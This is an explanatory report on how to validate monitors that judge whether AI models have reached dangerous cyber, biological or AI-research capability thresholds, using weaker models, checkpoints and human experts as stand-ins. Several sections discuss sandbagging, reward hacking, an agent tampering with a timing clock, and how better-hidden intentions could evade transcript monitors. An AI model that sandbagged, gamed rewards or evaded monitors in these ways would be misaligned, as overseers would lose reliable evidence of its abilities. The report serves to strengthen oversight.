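# Testing Detectors of Dangerous AI Capability on Weaker Thresholds, Past Checkpoints and Human Experts

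## Why a capability monitor lacks real cases to be tested on

A capability monitor is a procedure, often itself an AI system, that examines evidence about an AI model and judges whether the model has a given capability. This report covers dangerous capabilities, chiefly breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and speeding up AI research. Developers of the largest models use these judgements when they decide how tightly to guard a new model and whom to give it to. If the monitor misses a dangerous model, the developer may release it with safeguards meant for a weaker one. Measuring how often the monitor misses requires testing it on models that have the dangerous capability, and for most of these capabilities nobody knows of any such model.

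### Thresholds and why developers set them

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of skill, written down in advance, at which a developer intends to take stronger precautions. OpenAI has kept a list of these thresholds since December 2023, and its highest for cybersecurity is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical in either of two ways. It can find and build working exploits for zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. Or it can devise a new strategy of attack against well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

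Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on tests and risks published with the model. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the upper level, CB-2, could replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons.

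Developers fix such levels ahead of time because the alternative is to wait for the harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem that a developer has to prepare for severe harms before it has clear evidence of the capabilities behind them. They propose that the developer name the level at which misuse could occur, tie that level to a measurable score on a set of tasks, and have safeguards ready by the time models are forecast to reach it. Below the threshold, the developer can leave the safeguards off by making what they call an inability case, an argument that the model is safe because it cannot do the harm.

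Missed dangers and false alarms both do harm. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model named Astra, and paused all internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. The company later tightened the default limits on what its GPT-6.2 models will do in cybersecurity and conceded, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), that this obstructs some legitimate research into software flaws. Such precautions are wasted if the model was never dangerous.

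### What a monitor reads and what comes out

A capability monitor can use test scores, transcripts of a model's work, or the model's internal activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs). The simplest monitor is a test score with a cutoff, but once the best models solve nearly every problem in a test, their scores no longer separate them.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) offers a way around this. A language model acts as judge and reads transcripts of problems that the target model solved correctly, alongside correct transcripts from older models whose capabilities the researchers already know. Because every answer is correct, the judge can only assess how the models solved the problems. Of the protocols tried in the paper, judging in pairs gave the most accurate estimates of the target's capability, and these estimates put more likelihood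 on the true value than the baseline did. The method produces a number on a scale, so using it to monitor for a threshold requires adding a cutoff at or above which the monitor flags the model.

A capability monitor assesses what a model is able to do, including abilities it may never have shown. In AI safety, "monitor" can also mean a system that checks what a model is doing. The monitors that OpenAI attached to Astra in August are of this second kind, and they read the model's written reasoning and interrupt risky actions.

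### Two error rates, and only one of them measurable

Suppose a tester has 100 models and knows which 20 have reached the threshold and which 80 have not. The monitor gives a verdict on each model.

| | Has reached the threshold | Has not reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the model | 17 | 8 |
| Monitor does not flag it | 3 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that the monitor flags, here 17/20, or 0.85. The false-alarm rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags, here 8/80, or 0.10. Each rate comes from its own column, and the tester can't estimate it from the other column, however much data that column holds. Both rates depend on the same cutoff. Lowering it can raise either rate but never reduce it, so reducing misses generally means more false alarms.

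For most thresholds, there are no positives, so the left-hand column of the table is empty and sensitivity becomes 0/0. The false-alarm rate is still 0.10, and a tester could refine that estimate with thousands of harmless models. But a broken monitor that never flags anything would raise no false alarms and give the right verdict on all 80 models, so it would beat the monitor in the table on every remaining figure.

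A target positive is a model that has truly reached the target threshold, the dangerous level of capability that the monitor is meant to detect. Confidence in the monitor grows slowly once a few of these models turn up. Let *s* be the monitor's true sensitivity. If the positives are independent, the chance that the monitor catches all *n* of them is *s*^*n*. If it does catch them all, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is the value of *s* at which that result would have only a 5% chance, and any lower value would make the result even less likely. Setting *s*^*n* = 0.05 gives *s* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

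| Positives, all caught | 95% lower bound on sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.905 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

With *n* = 0, the chance of a perfect record is 1 whatever the value of *s*, so the result excludes nothing. Even ten catches out of ten are compatible with a monitor that misses one dangerous model in four. A single miss among 30 positives lowers the bound from 0.905, the figure for a perfect record, to about 0.85.

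The assumption most likely to fail is that positive cases are independent. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with two sets of safeguards, so a tester who counted them as two positives would be counting the same evidence twice. Successive models from one company differ more, but they share data, methods and writing style, so a monitor that catches one will probably catch the others for the same reason.

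### Where the positives are missing

By December 2026, cybersecurity had a few plausible target positives at the highest level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of OpenAI's November system card, quotes the company's finding that both models meet the Critical threshold. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the August announcement, would be a third. Outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

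The label is open to some doubt even for these three models. Both halves of OpenAI's definition refer to hardened targets, but in tests by the security firm Irregular, which Infobae describes, no model succeeded against a fully protected target and the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved. Even if all three labels are correct, a monitor that caught every one of these models would have a lower bound of 0.37 on its detection rate, and that figure generously assumes that three models from one company's product line are independent cases.

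There are no real cases at the upper levels of biological capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate sets of tests for the High and Critical biological thresholds, and OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at High, the lower of the two. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step up in biological capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, puts that model at CB-1 and short of CB-2. Anthropic reached the same verdict in November on its newer Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

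For AI research, the number of real cases depends on whose judgement one accepts. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at High for self-improvement, the first model it has released to the public at that level, and rates the smaller Sol below High. One positive at High gives a bound of only 0.05, which is almost uninformative. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's second autonomy threshold, but Mowshowitz disputes this. He cites an estimate by METR, which tests advanced models, that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic's yardstick in the Opus 5.5 card was a sustained twofold acceleration. METR's estimate is for a different, internal model, which Mowshowitz considers close in capability to Mythos 5.2. Because the estimate is so close to the yardstick, a tester could not enter Mythos 5.2 in either column of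 the table with much confidence.

### Cases that can stand in

A surrogate positive is a case that stands in for a target positive. It falls below or outside the target threshold, and the tester knows its true status. Establishing that status is a separate problem, since a model may have a skill but fail the test because nobody drew it out. Natural surrogate positives, which already exist and were not built for the purpose, come from three places.

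One substitute for real cases is a weaker level of the same capability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rated the GPT-5.6 models below Critical in cybersecurity. Two of them, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but OpenAI found them unable to carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. They are therefore negatives for a monitor meant to detect the full attack capability. If a tester lowers the threshold to "can find vulnerabilities", they become positives, and the tester can count how often the monitor detects or misses them.

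Training history supplies another kind of test case. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the finished model can write a working exploit for a published flaw but the earliest checkpoints cannot, a tester can find the first checkpoint that can. The tester can then run the monitor on the whole sequence as though the outcome were still unknown, and note whether it raises the alarm before that point, after it, or never.

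Human experts can also supply test cases. A penetration tester breaks into a client's network with permission and reports how. The commands and notes from a job that ended in control of the network record an expert's skill, and a monitor that reads transcripts can read them too. Of the three sources, only this one can show skill at or above the target level before any AI has it. The drawback is that the expert is not an AI and does not write like one.

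Testers can also manufacture positive cases, for instance by instructing an ordinary model to write as a master hacker would, or by training it to produce such answers. These imitations are easy to produce in large numbers, but they reflect their makers' assumptions about what a dangerous model looks like. A monitor might score perfectly on them by flagging swagger and jargon, even though the transcripts contain no real skill to detect. GPT-5.6 Sol can actually find vulnerabilities, and nobody designed its transcripts to look alarming. This is the main advantage of natural surrogates, although they fall short of the target in other ways.

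### The safety buffer

Lower capability levels are also worth testing because developers often want the alarm to go off before a model reaches the threshold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes this arrangement, called a safety buffer. The developer tests for precursor capabilities, weaker skills that it expects to appear before the dangerous one. If it finds none, it assumes that it can safely scale up the model by a certain amount, and it tests again before reaching that limit. Barnett and Thiergart find the idea stated openly in Anthropic's first safety policy and Google DeepMind's framework, and implied in OpenAI's.

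With a buffer between the alarm level and the dangerous level, a model at the alarm level is a real test case for the alarm rather than a stand-in. A tester who has enough such models can measure the alarm's sensitivity at that level directly. The remaining question is whether the buffer is wide enough.

Suppose a developer tests its model each time it doubles the computing power used for training. If the dangerous skill takes four times as much computing power as the precursor, two tests fall in the gap between them. If a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.8 and its misses are independent, the probability that it misses both times is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the monitor would be checking nearly the same model both times. If the dangerous skill takes only one and a half times as much computing power as the precursor, there may be no test in the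 gap.

Barnett and Thiergart regard the whole scheme as poorly supported. The gap may be narrower than the developer planned for, or a third factor may produce the precursor and the dangerous capability together, leaving no warning period. More computing power can close the gap, but so can a better training method or a better way of drawing out a model's skill. Shah and colleagues are more hopeful. They rely on what they call approximate continuity, the expectation that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. However, they make no claim about calendar time, and they think it plausible that AI will speed up its own development.

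That reservation matters for anyone who has to act on the alarm. The GPT-5.6 system card, dated 9 July 2026, reported that the models fell short of Critical in cybersecurity. On 7 August, 29 days later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. The two dates belong to different models whose development must have overlapped, so they do not measure the size of the gap in training, but they give some idea of how little time a developer may have between one verdict and the next.

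## How a case is known to be positive or negative

To test a monitor on a surrogate case, the tester has to know whether the case is positive or negative. Suppose a monitor flags a model that has never written a working exploit. The flag may be a false alarm, or the monitor may have detected a skill that no test has revealed, and the tester can't score the flag without knowing which. Positive labels are much easier to establish than negative ones, because a verified success shows that the model can do the task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers' elicitation (their effort to get the model to show its full ability) was weak, or that the model held back.

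### What a success settles

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a positive that is easy to label. In expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and linked them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the sealed compartment for web content, and ran commands on the machine underneath. The label depends on whether the commands ran, so nobody has to judge the model's prose or guess its intentions.

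*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) expresses the asymmetry as a likelihood ratio, the factor by which a result changes the odds that a model has an ability. If a procedure reports a false success with probability ε, a success that the testers can reproduce has a ratio of 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, such a success raises the odds a hundredfold. If even a capable model would rarely succeed on the prompts used, a run of failures has a ratio close to 1, because capable and incapable models would both fail nearly every time.

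It is important to keep ε small, and a model that saw the answers during training can produce a false success. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was worried about such contamination, so it built a second test from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test. It also discovered and used two flaws that were still unknown to V8's maintainers, which it is very unlikely to have memorised.

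Passing a test shows only that a model has the skill the test required. Astra is a positive for "can write exploits for browser flaws". Whether it is also a positive for Critical depends on how one reads "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's definition. The gap between the tested skill and the dangerous capability is wider in biology, because nobody can try out a weapon design the way they can run an exploit. Experts can therefore accept a strong result on a laboratory exercise and still disagree about how dangerous the model is.

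### What a failure leaves open

According to Barnett and Thiergart, one of the basic limits of testing is that it cannot establish upper bounds on capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) presents a formal model of the consequences, in which test results give a lower-bound estimate of how dangerous a system is. The more the tests miss, the further this estimate falls below the truth. In one example, the chance of detecting a danger drops to 0.1 beyond a certain level of capability, perhaps because the evaluators lacked the resources to design harder tests. The probability that they never notice the system crossing the danger threshold is then around 0.1 in the better of two scenarios and 0.4 in the worse.

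Holding back on purpose, or sandbagging, is harder to model. Multiple-choice tests offer a possible check, since a model that knows the right answers and avoids them should score below chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this check to three small models in four subjects, comparing their accuracy with a chance rate of 10%. When told to underperform, the models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. Larger models might behave differently, but an ordinary-looking bad score still does not prove honest effort. A tester who labels a model negative because of such a score is assuming that it is not concealing its ability.

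### How many failures make a negative

Even with full effort and good elicitation, a few failures are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats a negative claim as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a success rate *p*₀ that would be worrying and starts by assuming that the model's true rate *p* is at least that high. The tester then runs *n* independent trials and counts the successes, *k*. If *k* or fewer successes would be improbable at a true rate of *p*₀, the tester rejects the assumption and concludes that *p* < *p*₀.

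The simplest case is *k* = 0. A model with a true success rate of *p*₀ fails all *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*₀)^*n*. To claim "below 1%" at 95% confidence, the tester needs 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07, or at least 299 straight failures. Showing that a monitor's sensitivity is above 0.99 likewise takes 299 straight catches, because the arithmetic is the same with successes and failures swapped.

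| Trials, all failed | Success rate excluded at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 12 | above 22% |
| 30 | above 9.5% |
| 100 | above 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% or more |
| 2,995 | 0.1% or more |

Tests that need hours of computing or expert supervision are likely to fall near the top of this table. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their method to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings were statistically underpowered for the policy claims based on them.

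A tester who runs 299 trials may still fail to get the label. If the model's true success rate is 0.5%, the claim "below 1%" is correct, but the chance of 299 straight failures is only 0.995^299, or about 22%. Allowing one success raises the requirement to 473 trials. Testing ten capabilities at once also raises the requirement. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that the paper covers, divides the permitted error of 5% by ten, so each capability needs 528 straight failures.

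Sequential testing saves some of this effort. After each trial, the tester divides the likelihood of the results so far at a worrying rate by their likelihood at an acceptable rate, and stops once the ratio is decisive in either direction. According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

These labels define an ability by its success rate, which is odd because a single verified success shows that a model can do the task. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts is a true negative for "1% or more", but an attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts with it has a 63% chance of at least one success. The label therefore has to include *p*₀, and a sensible *p*₀ depends on how many attempts an attacker could make and whether failed attempts have consequences for the attacker.

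Testers are most likely to violate the assumption that trials are independent. Test questions often come in families built from one template, and a model that fails one member will probably fail the rest. Kaur uses the standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so a tester would need about 1,017 questions to match 299 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation certainly reduces the effective number of trials. Attempts by a human expert can also be dependent, and a hundred attempts that each build on the last should be counted as one trial.

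The success rate also depends on both the model and the testing procedure. Suppose a team of skilled testers can draw out a certain ability in 90% of campaigns against models that have it, and never gets a false success from models that lack it. Two independent campaigns against a model with the ability would both fail only 1% of the time, so two good campaigns that fail can be stronger evidence than hundreds of careless prompts. But to know that the rate is 90%, the testers need to try their procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the ability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely construct such models but almost never report the resulting rate.

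There is usually no positive control at the target threshold, for the same reason that nobody can measure the monitor's sensitivity there. Controls do exist at lower levels. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol can find software vulnerabilities, so if a team reliably elicits this skill from Sol but fails to elicit it from another model, it has some reason to think the other model lacks the skill.

A record with no successes is also evidence only about the kind of task that the tester sampled. Hundreds of failed attacks on browsers don't show what a model is unable to do to industrial control systems, unless something links the two. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, study when results on some tasks in a family can support a guarantee about the whole family. In one setting they analyse, the number of samples required depends on a measure of how much the test environments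 differ.

### A precaution is not a label

Developers publish verdicts on their own models, but these can't always be used as labels. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, it was relying on a few days of preliminary evaluations and on expert opinion. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had not classified the model as Critical and was still testing it. "Cannot rule out" means that the evidence was too weak for a negative label, but not necessarily strong enough for a positive one.

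Such a decision also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards, and a careful group will recommend strong ones well before it is sure that a model is dangerous. Suppose that wrongly treating a dangerous model as safe is 100 times as harmful as needless delay. The rule that minimises expected harm, which Kaur sets out, then calls for delay whenever the odds that the model is dangerous exceed 1 to 100. A developer following this rule would be right to delay a model with a 2% chance of being dangerous, even though 98 of 100 such models would be harmless.

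Counting a model as positive because its developer took precautions would make the measured sensitivity unreliable. Suppose developers have taken precautions over 20 models, but only ten have truly reached the threshold. A monitor that flags nine of those ten and one of the others has a sensitivity of 0.9, but a tester who counted all 20 as positives would report 0.5. The measured sensitivity can also be too high. A monitor that uses the same test scores as the developer's safety group will tend to flag the models that the group was cautious about, and it could score close to 1.0 just by doing so.

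By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. This verdict is a better candidate for a label because it is based on exploits that worked. It still depends on a judgement that these exploits meet the level OpenAI defined. A tester who doubts that judgement can label the model by what it did instead of as "Critical", for example as able to turn unknown browser flaws into a complete attack.

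### Why skill is easier to label than deception

Researchers who build deception detectors have a worse version of this problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples needed to test one. They focus on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. To measure how well a detector finds it, a tester needs cases confidently labelled as deceptive or honest. Those labels depend on what the model believes and wants, neither of which is easy to establish.

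One obstacle is that deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably does so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a false answer is deceptive. One test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility and had the President question it. The model gave a false answer, but it also described its own posture and steady gaze, as if writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in this test, it often named an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part, like an actor on stage, rather than trying to deceive anyone.

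A prompt can also change what a model believes. After the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They think the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity, in which case it was not lying.

These obstacles mostly disappear when the task is to show that a model has a capability whose result can be checked. A working exploit demonstrates the capability even if the model was playing the part of a hacker, and whichever company it thought had built it. The distinction between reflex and strategy does have a counterpart here, because a model may recall a known solution rather than find a new one. The difference matters because a dangerous model has to cope with new targets, but a tester can find out which the model is doing by giving it fresh problems, as OpenAI did with recent V8 flaws.

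The obstacles arise again when the tester needs a negative case. A model that fails may be pretending to be a weaker model, and a prompt that changes its beliefs about itself might also change how hard it tries. They also arise for positive cases when no one can run the result. If experts grade a written plan for a biological experiment, a model that fluently imitates expertise may fool them, so it becomes hard to tell whether the model can do the task or only sounds as if it can.

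Smith and colleagues examine several ways around the shortage of labels and find them useful but insufficient. One is to hope that detectors developed on simple cases will generalise to complex ones. They object that without true examples nobody can test whether this has worked, although they don't claim it will fail. A developer needs evidence that a detector works before taking a costly step such as pausing deployment. The objection applies fully to capability monitors. Even if a tester knows for certain that GPT-5.6 Sol can find vulnerabilities, they can't infer the monitor's hit rate on far more capable models from its hit rate on models like Sol.

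One researcher who works on lie detection replied to the paper more optimistically, though he agreed that progress had been slow and that the pitfalls were real. He is hopeful about a narrower target, statements that the model believes to be false. He argues that for many factual claims, experiments can establish whether a model believes them, so a tester can label a false statement as a lie without determining what the model was trying to achieve. Smith and colleagues had considered this target and expect role-play and shifting beliefs to complicate it as well. The reply seems right about facts that a model treats consistently across many contexts, but less so where a prompt can change the belief. Capability testers similarly get a more reliable label for a less important property when they replace "dangerous in cybersecurity" with "can write a working exploit for this flaw".

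### Natural and constructed positives in one dataset

In October 2025, METR released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a labelled collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. METR had begun using language models to monitor its own evaluations for misbehaviour and had no reliable labels to check those monitors against. MALT's labels concern conduct, not capability, but the collection includes natural and constructed positives, and negatives that people have reviewed.

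| Kind of run | Number |
|---|---|
| Natural: reward hacking | 103 |
| Natural: giving up early | 32 |
| Natural: reasoning about elements of the task | 15 |
| Natural: other behaviour | 34 |
| Prompted: sandbagging-like behaviour | 1,505 |
| Benign after manual review | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not reviewed | 8,229 |

Reward hacking means earning a good score by getting around a task's rules instead of doing the task as intended. METR found the 103 natural cases through suspicious scores, keyword searches and automated classification, and people then reviewed each one. These are real examples, but the search favoured conspicuous runs, so less obvious hacks with ordinary scores would have been more likely to go unreviewed.

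METR constructed its sandbagging cases because it looked for natural sandbagging and didn't find any. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, which would have given the answer away, so METR had a second model edit out the references. It ran the natural and benign transcripts through the same editing so that signs of editing would not identify the positives. This produced a large set of clearly labelled sandbagging cases, all from one model acting on instructions.

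METR's monitors were language models that read each transcript and gave it a suspicion score from 0 to 10. METR measured their performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff varies. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every positive above every negative gives 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

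An AUROC averages over all cutoffs, including some that nobody would use. METR estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of runs. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. If the 103 natural cases of reward hacking are treated as independent, the sampling error on the 87% is roughly six or seven percentage points either way. The sampling error on the 78% is only about two points, because there were about 1,500 constructed cases of sandbagging. But those cases show how well a monitor detects Claude 3.7 Sonnet pretending to be bad at things, and collecting more of them would not make the 78% a better estimate of how well monitors detect real sandbagging.

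The gap between 0.96 and 0.91 does not show that natural cases are easier to catch, because MALT's natural and constructed positives are examples of different behaviours. Prompting models to reward-hack did not work very well, and no natural sandbagging was found, so natural and constructed cases can't be compared for either behaviour. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor made little difference to the detection of reward hacking but clearly hurt the detection of sandbagging, which often leaves no sign in the finished work.

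METR warns that strong performance on MALT is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real-world risks. The constructed cases are often obvious, and a model that hid its intentions better could evade a monitor that does well on them. The natural cases are few and lack variety. Some sandbagging may be impossible to detect from a transcript, since a strong model imitating a weak one could produce the same transcript as a weak model. The monitors also missed some blatant cases. One monitor gave a suspicion score of zero to a run in which the agent had tampered with the clock used to time its program.

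Testers can find natural positives for capability by results, which is an advantage over those in MALT. An exploit that works counts as a positive whether or not the transcript looks alarming, so the sample need not lean towards conspicuous cases. For negatives, MALT shows the risk of leaving runs unreviewed. METR estimates that 6% of the labels on its unreviewed runs are wrong. That is about 490 runs, more than twice the number of natural positive labels in the whole dataset, so METR reports monitor results only on reviewed runs.

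Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.87 and an actual false-alarm rate of 0.05, but 6% of the negatives used to test it are really positives. The measured false-alarm rate would be 0.94 × 0.05 + 0.06 × 0.87, or about 0.10. This is twice the actual rate, because the tester would count correct detections as false alarms. The same can happen to a capability monitor if the tester's negatives are models that merely failed a short test. Developers can also create more reliable negatives during training.

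## What must hold for a result on surrogates to carry over

Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 surrogate positives. A developer relying on it needs to know what share of target positives it would flag. The transfer gap is the monitor's sensitivity on surrogates minus its sensitivity on targets. If the gap is zero, the monitor would also flag 90% of target positives, but if it is 40 points, the monitor would miss half of all dangerous models. Nobody can measure the gap without target positives, so the developer has to argue that it is small.

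Doctors have a similar problem when they use a test outside the setting where researchers evaluated it. Irwig, Bossuyt and colleagues (2002), in *Designing studies to ensure that estimates of test accuracy are transferable*, warn that people often think of accuracy as a fixed characteristic of a test, although even a test that researchers evaluated well can perform very differently elsewhere. For capability monitors, the argument that a result carries over has five premises:

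1. The surrogate's label is true.
2. Surrogates and targets leave the same kind of evidence for the monitor to read.
3. Sensitivity does not fall as capability rises.
4. Targets do not conceal their ability more than the surrogates did.
5. The negatives in the test resemble those that the monitor will meet in use.

If premises 1 to 4 hold, the monitor's sensitivity on targets is at least as high as on surrogates, apart from sampling error. The argument also needs premise 5, which concerns the false-alarm rate, because a monitor can reach perfect sensitivity by flagging everything. Premise 3 is about skill alone, with the kind of evidence and the degree of concealment held fixed. The gap between results on surrogates and targets could be small even if some premises are false, because errors in opposite directions can cancel, but a developer without targets could not tell if they had.

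### Premise 1: the surrogate's label is true

A verified success rarely produces a false positive label. Missed skills are a more serious problem. If the testers fail to draw out a skill that a model has, the model is left out of the count of positives. The monitor probably does worse on these models than on the counted ones, because a skill that stayed hidden in the testers' runs may leave little for the monitor to read. Leaving them out therefore makes the measured sensitivity too high.

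Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, describe the same bias in tests for whooping cough. In a study of 212 patients with fits of coughing, 27 had the disease. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, found only eight of them. A genetic test found ten, including five of the eight. Measured against culture, the genetic test has a sensitivity of 5/8, or 62.5%, but its true sensitivity is 10/27, or 37%. This bias occurs even though culture, like a working exploit, almost never gives a false positive.

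Measured sensitivity is also too high when the labels are based on the same evidence the monitor uses, as when a developer's safety group assigns labels using the monitor's test scores. Kohn and colleagues discuss a heart failure study in which two cardiologists who could see the chest x-rays decided which patients had the condition. An enlarged heart on the x-ray was then the best clinical predictor of heart failure, mainly because the cardiologists had given it a lot of weight.

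A tester can reduce both problems by taking labels from several sources that the monitor does not use. Among other remedies, Kohn and colleagues mention a composite standard, which counts a patient as ill if any of several tests is positive. For AI models, the sources could be skilled testers, a version of the model with extra training on the task, and outside users who report working exploits after release. The tester can recalculate the monitor's sensitivity as each source adds positives that the others missed. If it keeps falling, the original figure was too high. If it levels off, the remaining bias is probably small, although a skill that every source missed would still not be counted.

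### Premise 2: surrogates and targets leave the same kind of evidence

A monitor reacts to signs of a skill, and a target may have the skill without the signs. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* gives the example of rheumatoid arthritis, supposing that around 80% of patients carry an antibody called rheumatoid factor. A test that looks only for this antibody cannot properly detect the other 20%, however ill they are. If only half of the patients in another population carried it, the test's maximum sensitivity would fall from 80% to 50%, even if the test were unchanged.

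Surrogates can differ from targets in ways that have little to do with skill. A human expert writes terse notes, many current models write out their reasoning, and a future model might do most of its work without writing anything down. Changes between model generations have already made detectors less accurate. Judges that read transcripts underrated the first reasoning models, and probes, which read internal activations, have done worse on larger models' outputs.

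But a tester can look for many of these differences before any target exists, because the form of the evidence does not depend on dangerous skill. The tester can compare the newest models' transcripts of harmless work with the surrogates' transcripts for length, choice of tools and amount of written reasoning, and then remove from the surrogates' transcripts whatever the newest models no longer produce. If removing the written reasoning lowers the monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 60%, then 60% is the better forecast for a model that writes none. This check works only for changes that have already appeared in some model.

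### Premise 3: sensitivity does not fall as capability rises

Medical researchers have studied this premise as the spectrum effect, the change in a test's accuracy when the severity or mix of cases changes. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study with too narrow a range of sick or healthy people can misrepresent how a test will perform in practice.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how the effect arises. Each person has a true value of some trait, such as blood glucose, and has the disease if that value reaches a threshold. The test measures the trait with some error. This error often changes the result for people close to the threshold but rarely for people far from it, so sensitivity depends on how many of the sick are borderline cases. The paper compares two simulated populations in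 which 20% of people had the disease. In one, the trait followed a single bell curve, which put many of the sick just above the threshold, and the test's sensitivity was 85%. In the other, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and sensitivity was 98%.

Researchers often validate medical tests on severe cases, such as hospital patients, and doctors then use the tests on mild ones, for which the published sensitivity is too high. With capability monitors the order is reversed, since the tester validates on weaker models and the developer wants to catch stronger ones. If stronger models are easier to catch, surrogates underestimate the monitor's sensitivity and the transfer gap is negative.

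Studies of police officers trained to recognise drug use provide some evidence for this pattern outside medicine. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory experiment in which people took the same drugs at different doses. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the officers were less accurate on people who had taken the lower dose.

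To illustrate the conservative reading, suppose a monitor's score equals a model's true capability plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the monitor flags scores above 5. It will flag about 84% of surrogates with a true capability of 6. If the target threshold is 8, it will flag more than 99.9% of targets with a true capability of 8.5, because it misses one only when the error is −3.5 or lower.

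This result depends on keeping the cutoff at 5. A monitor with that cutoff raises an early alarm but does not distinguish dangerous models from the weaker ones used to test it. To distinguish them, a developer has to raise the cutoff to 8, and the monitor then flags only 69% of models with a capability of 8.5. If capability grows gradually, as Shah and colleagues expect, the first models to cross the threshold will be only slightly above it. They will be borderline cases, as the surrogates were at the lower cutoff, so their greater severity will no longer make them easier to detect.

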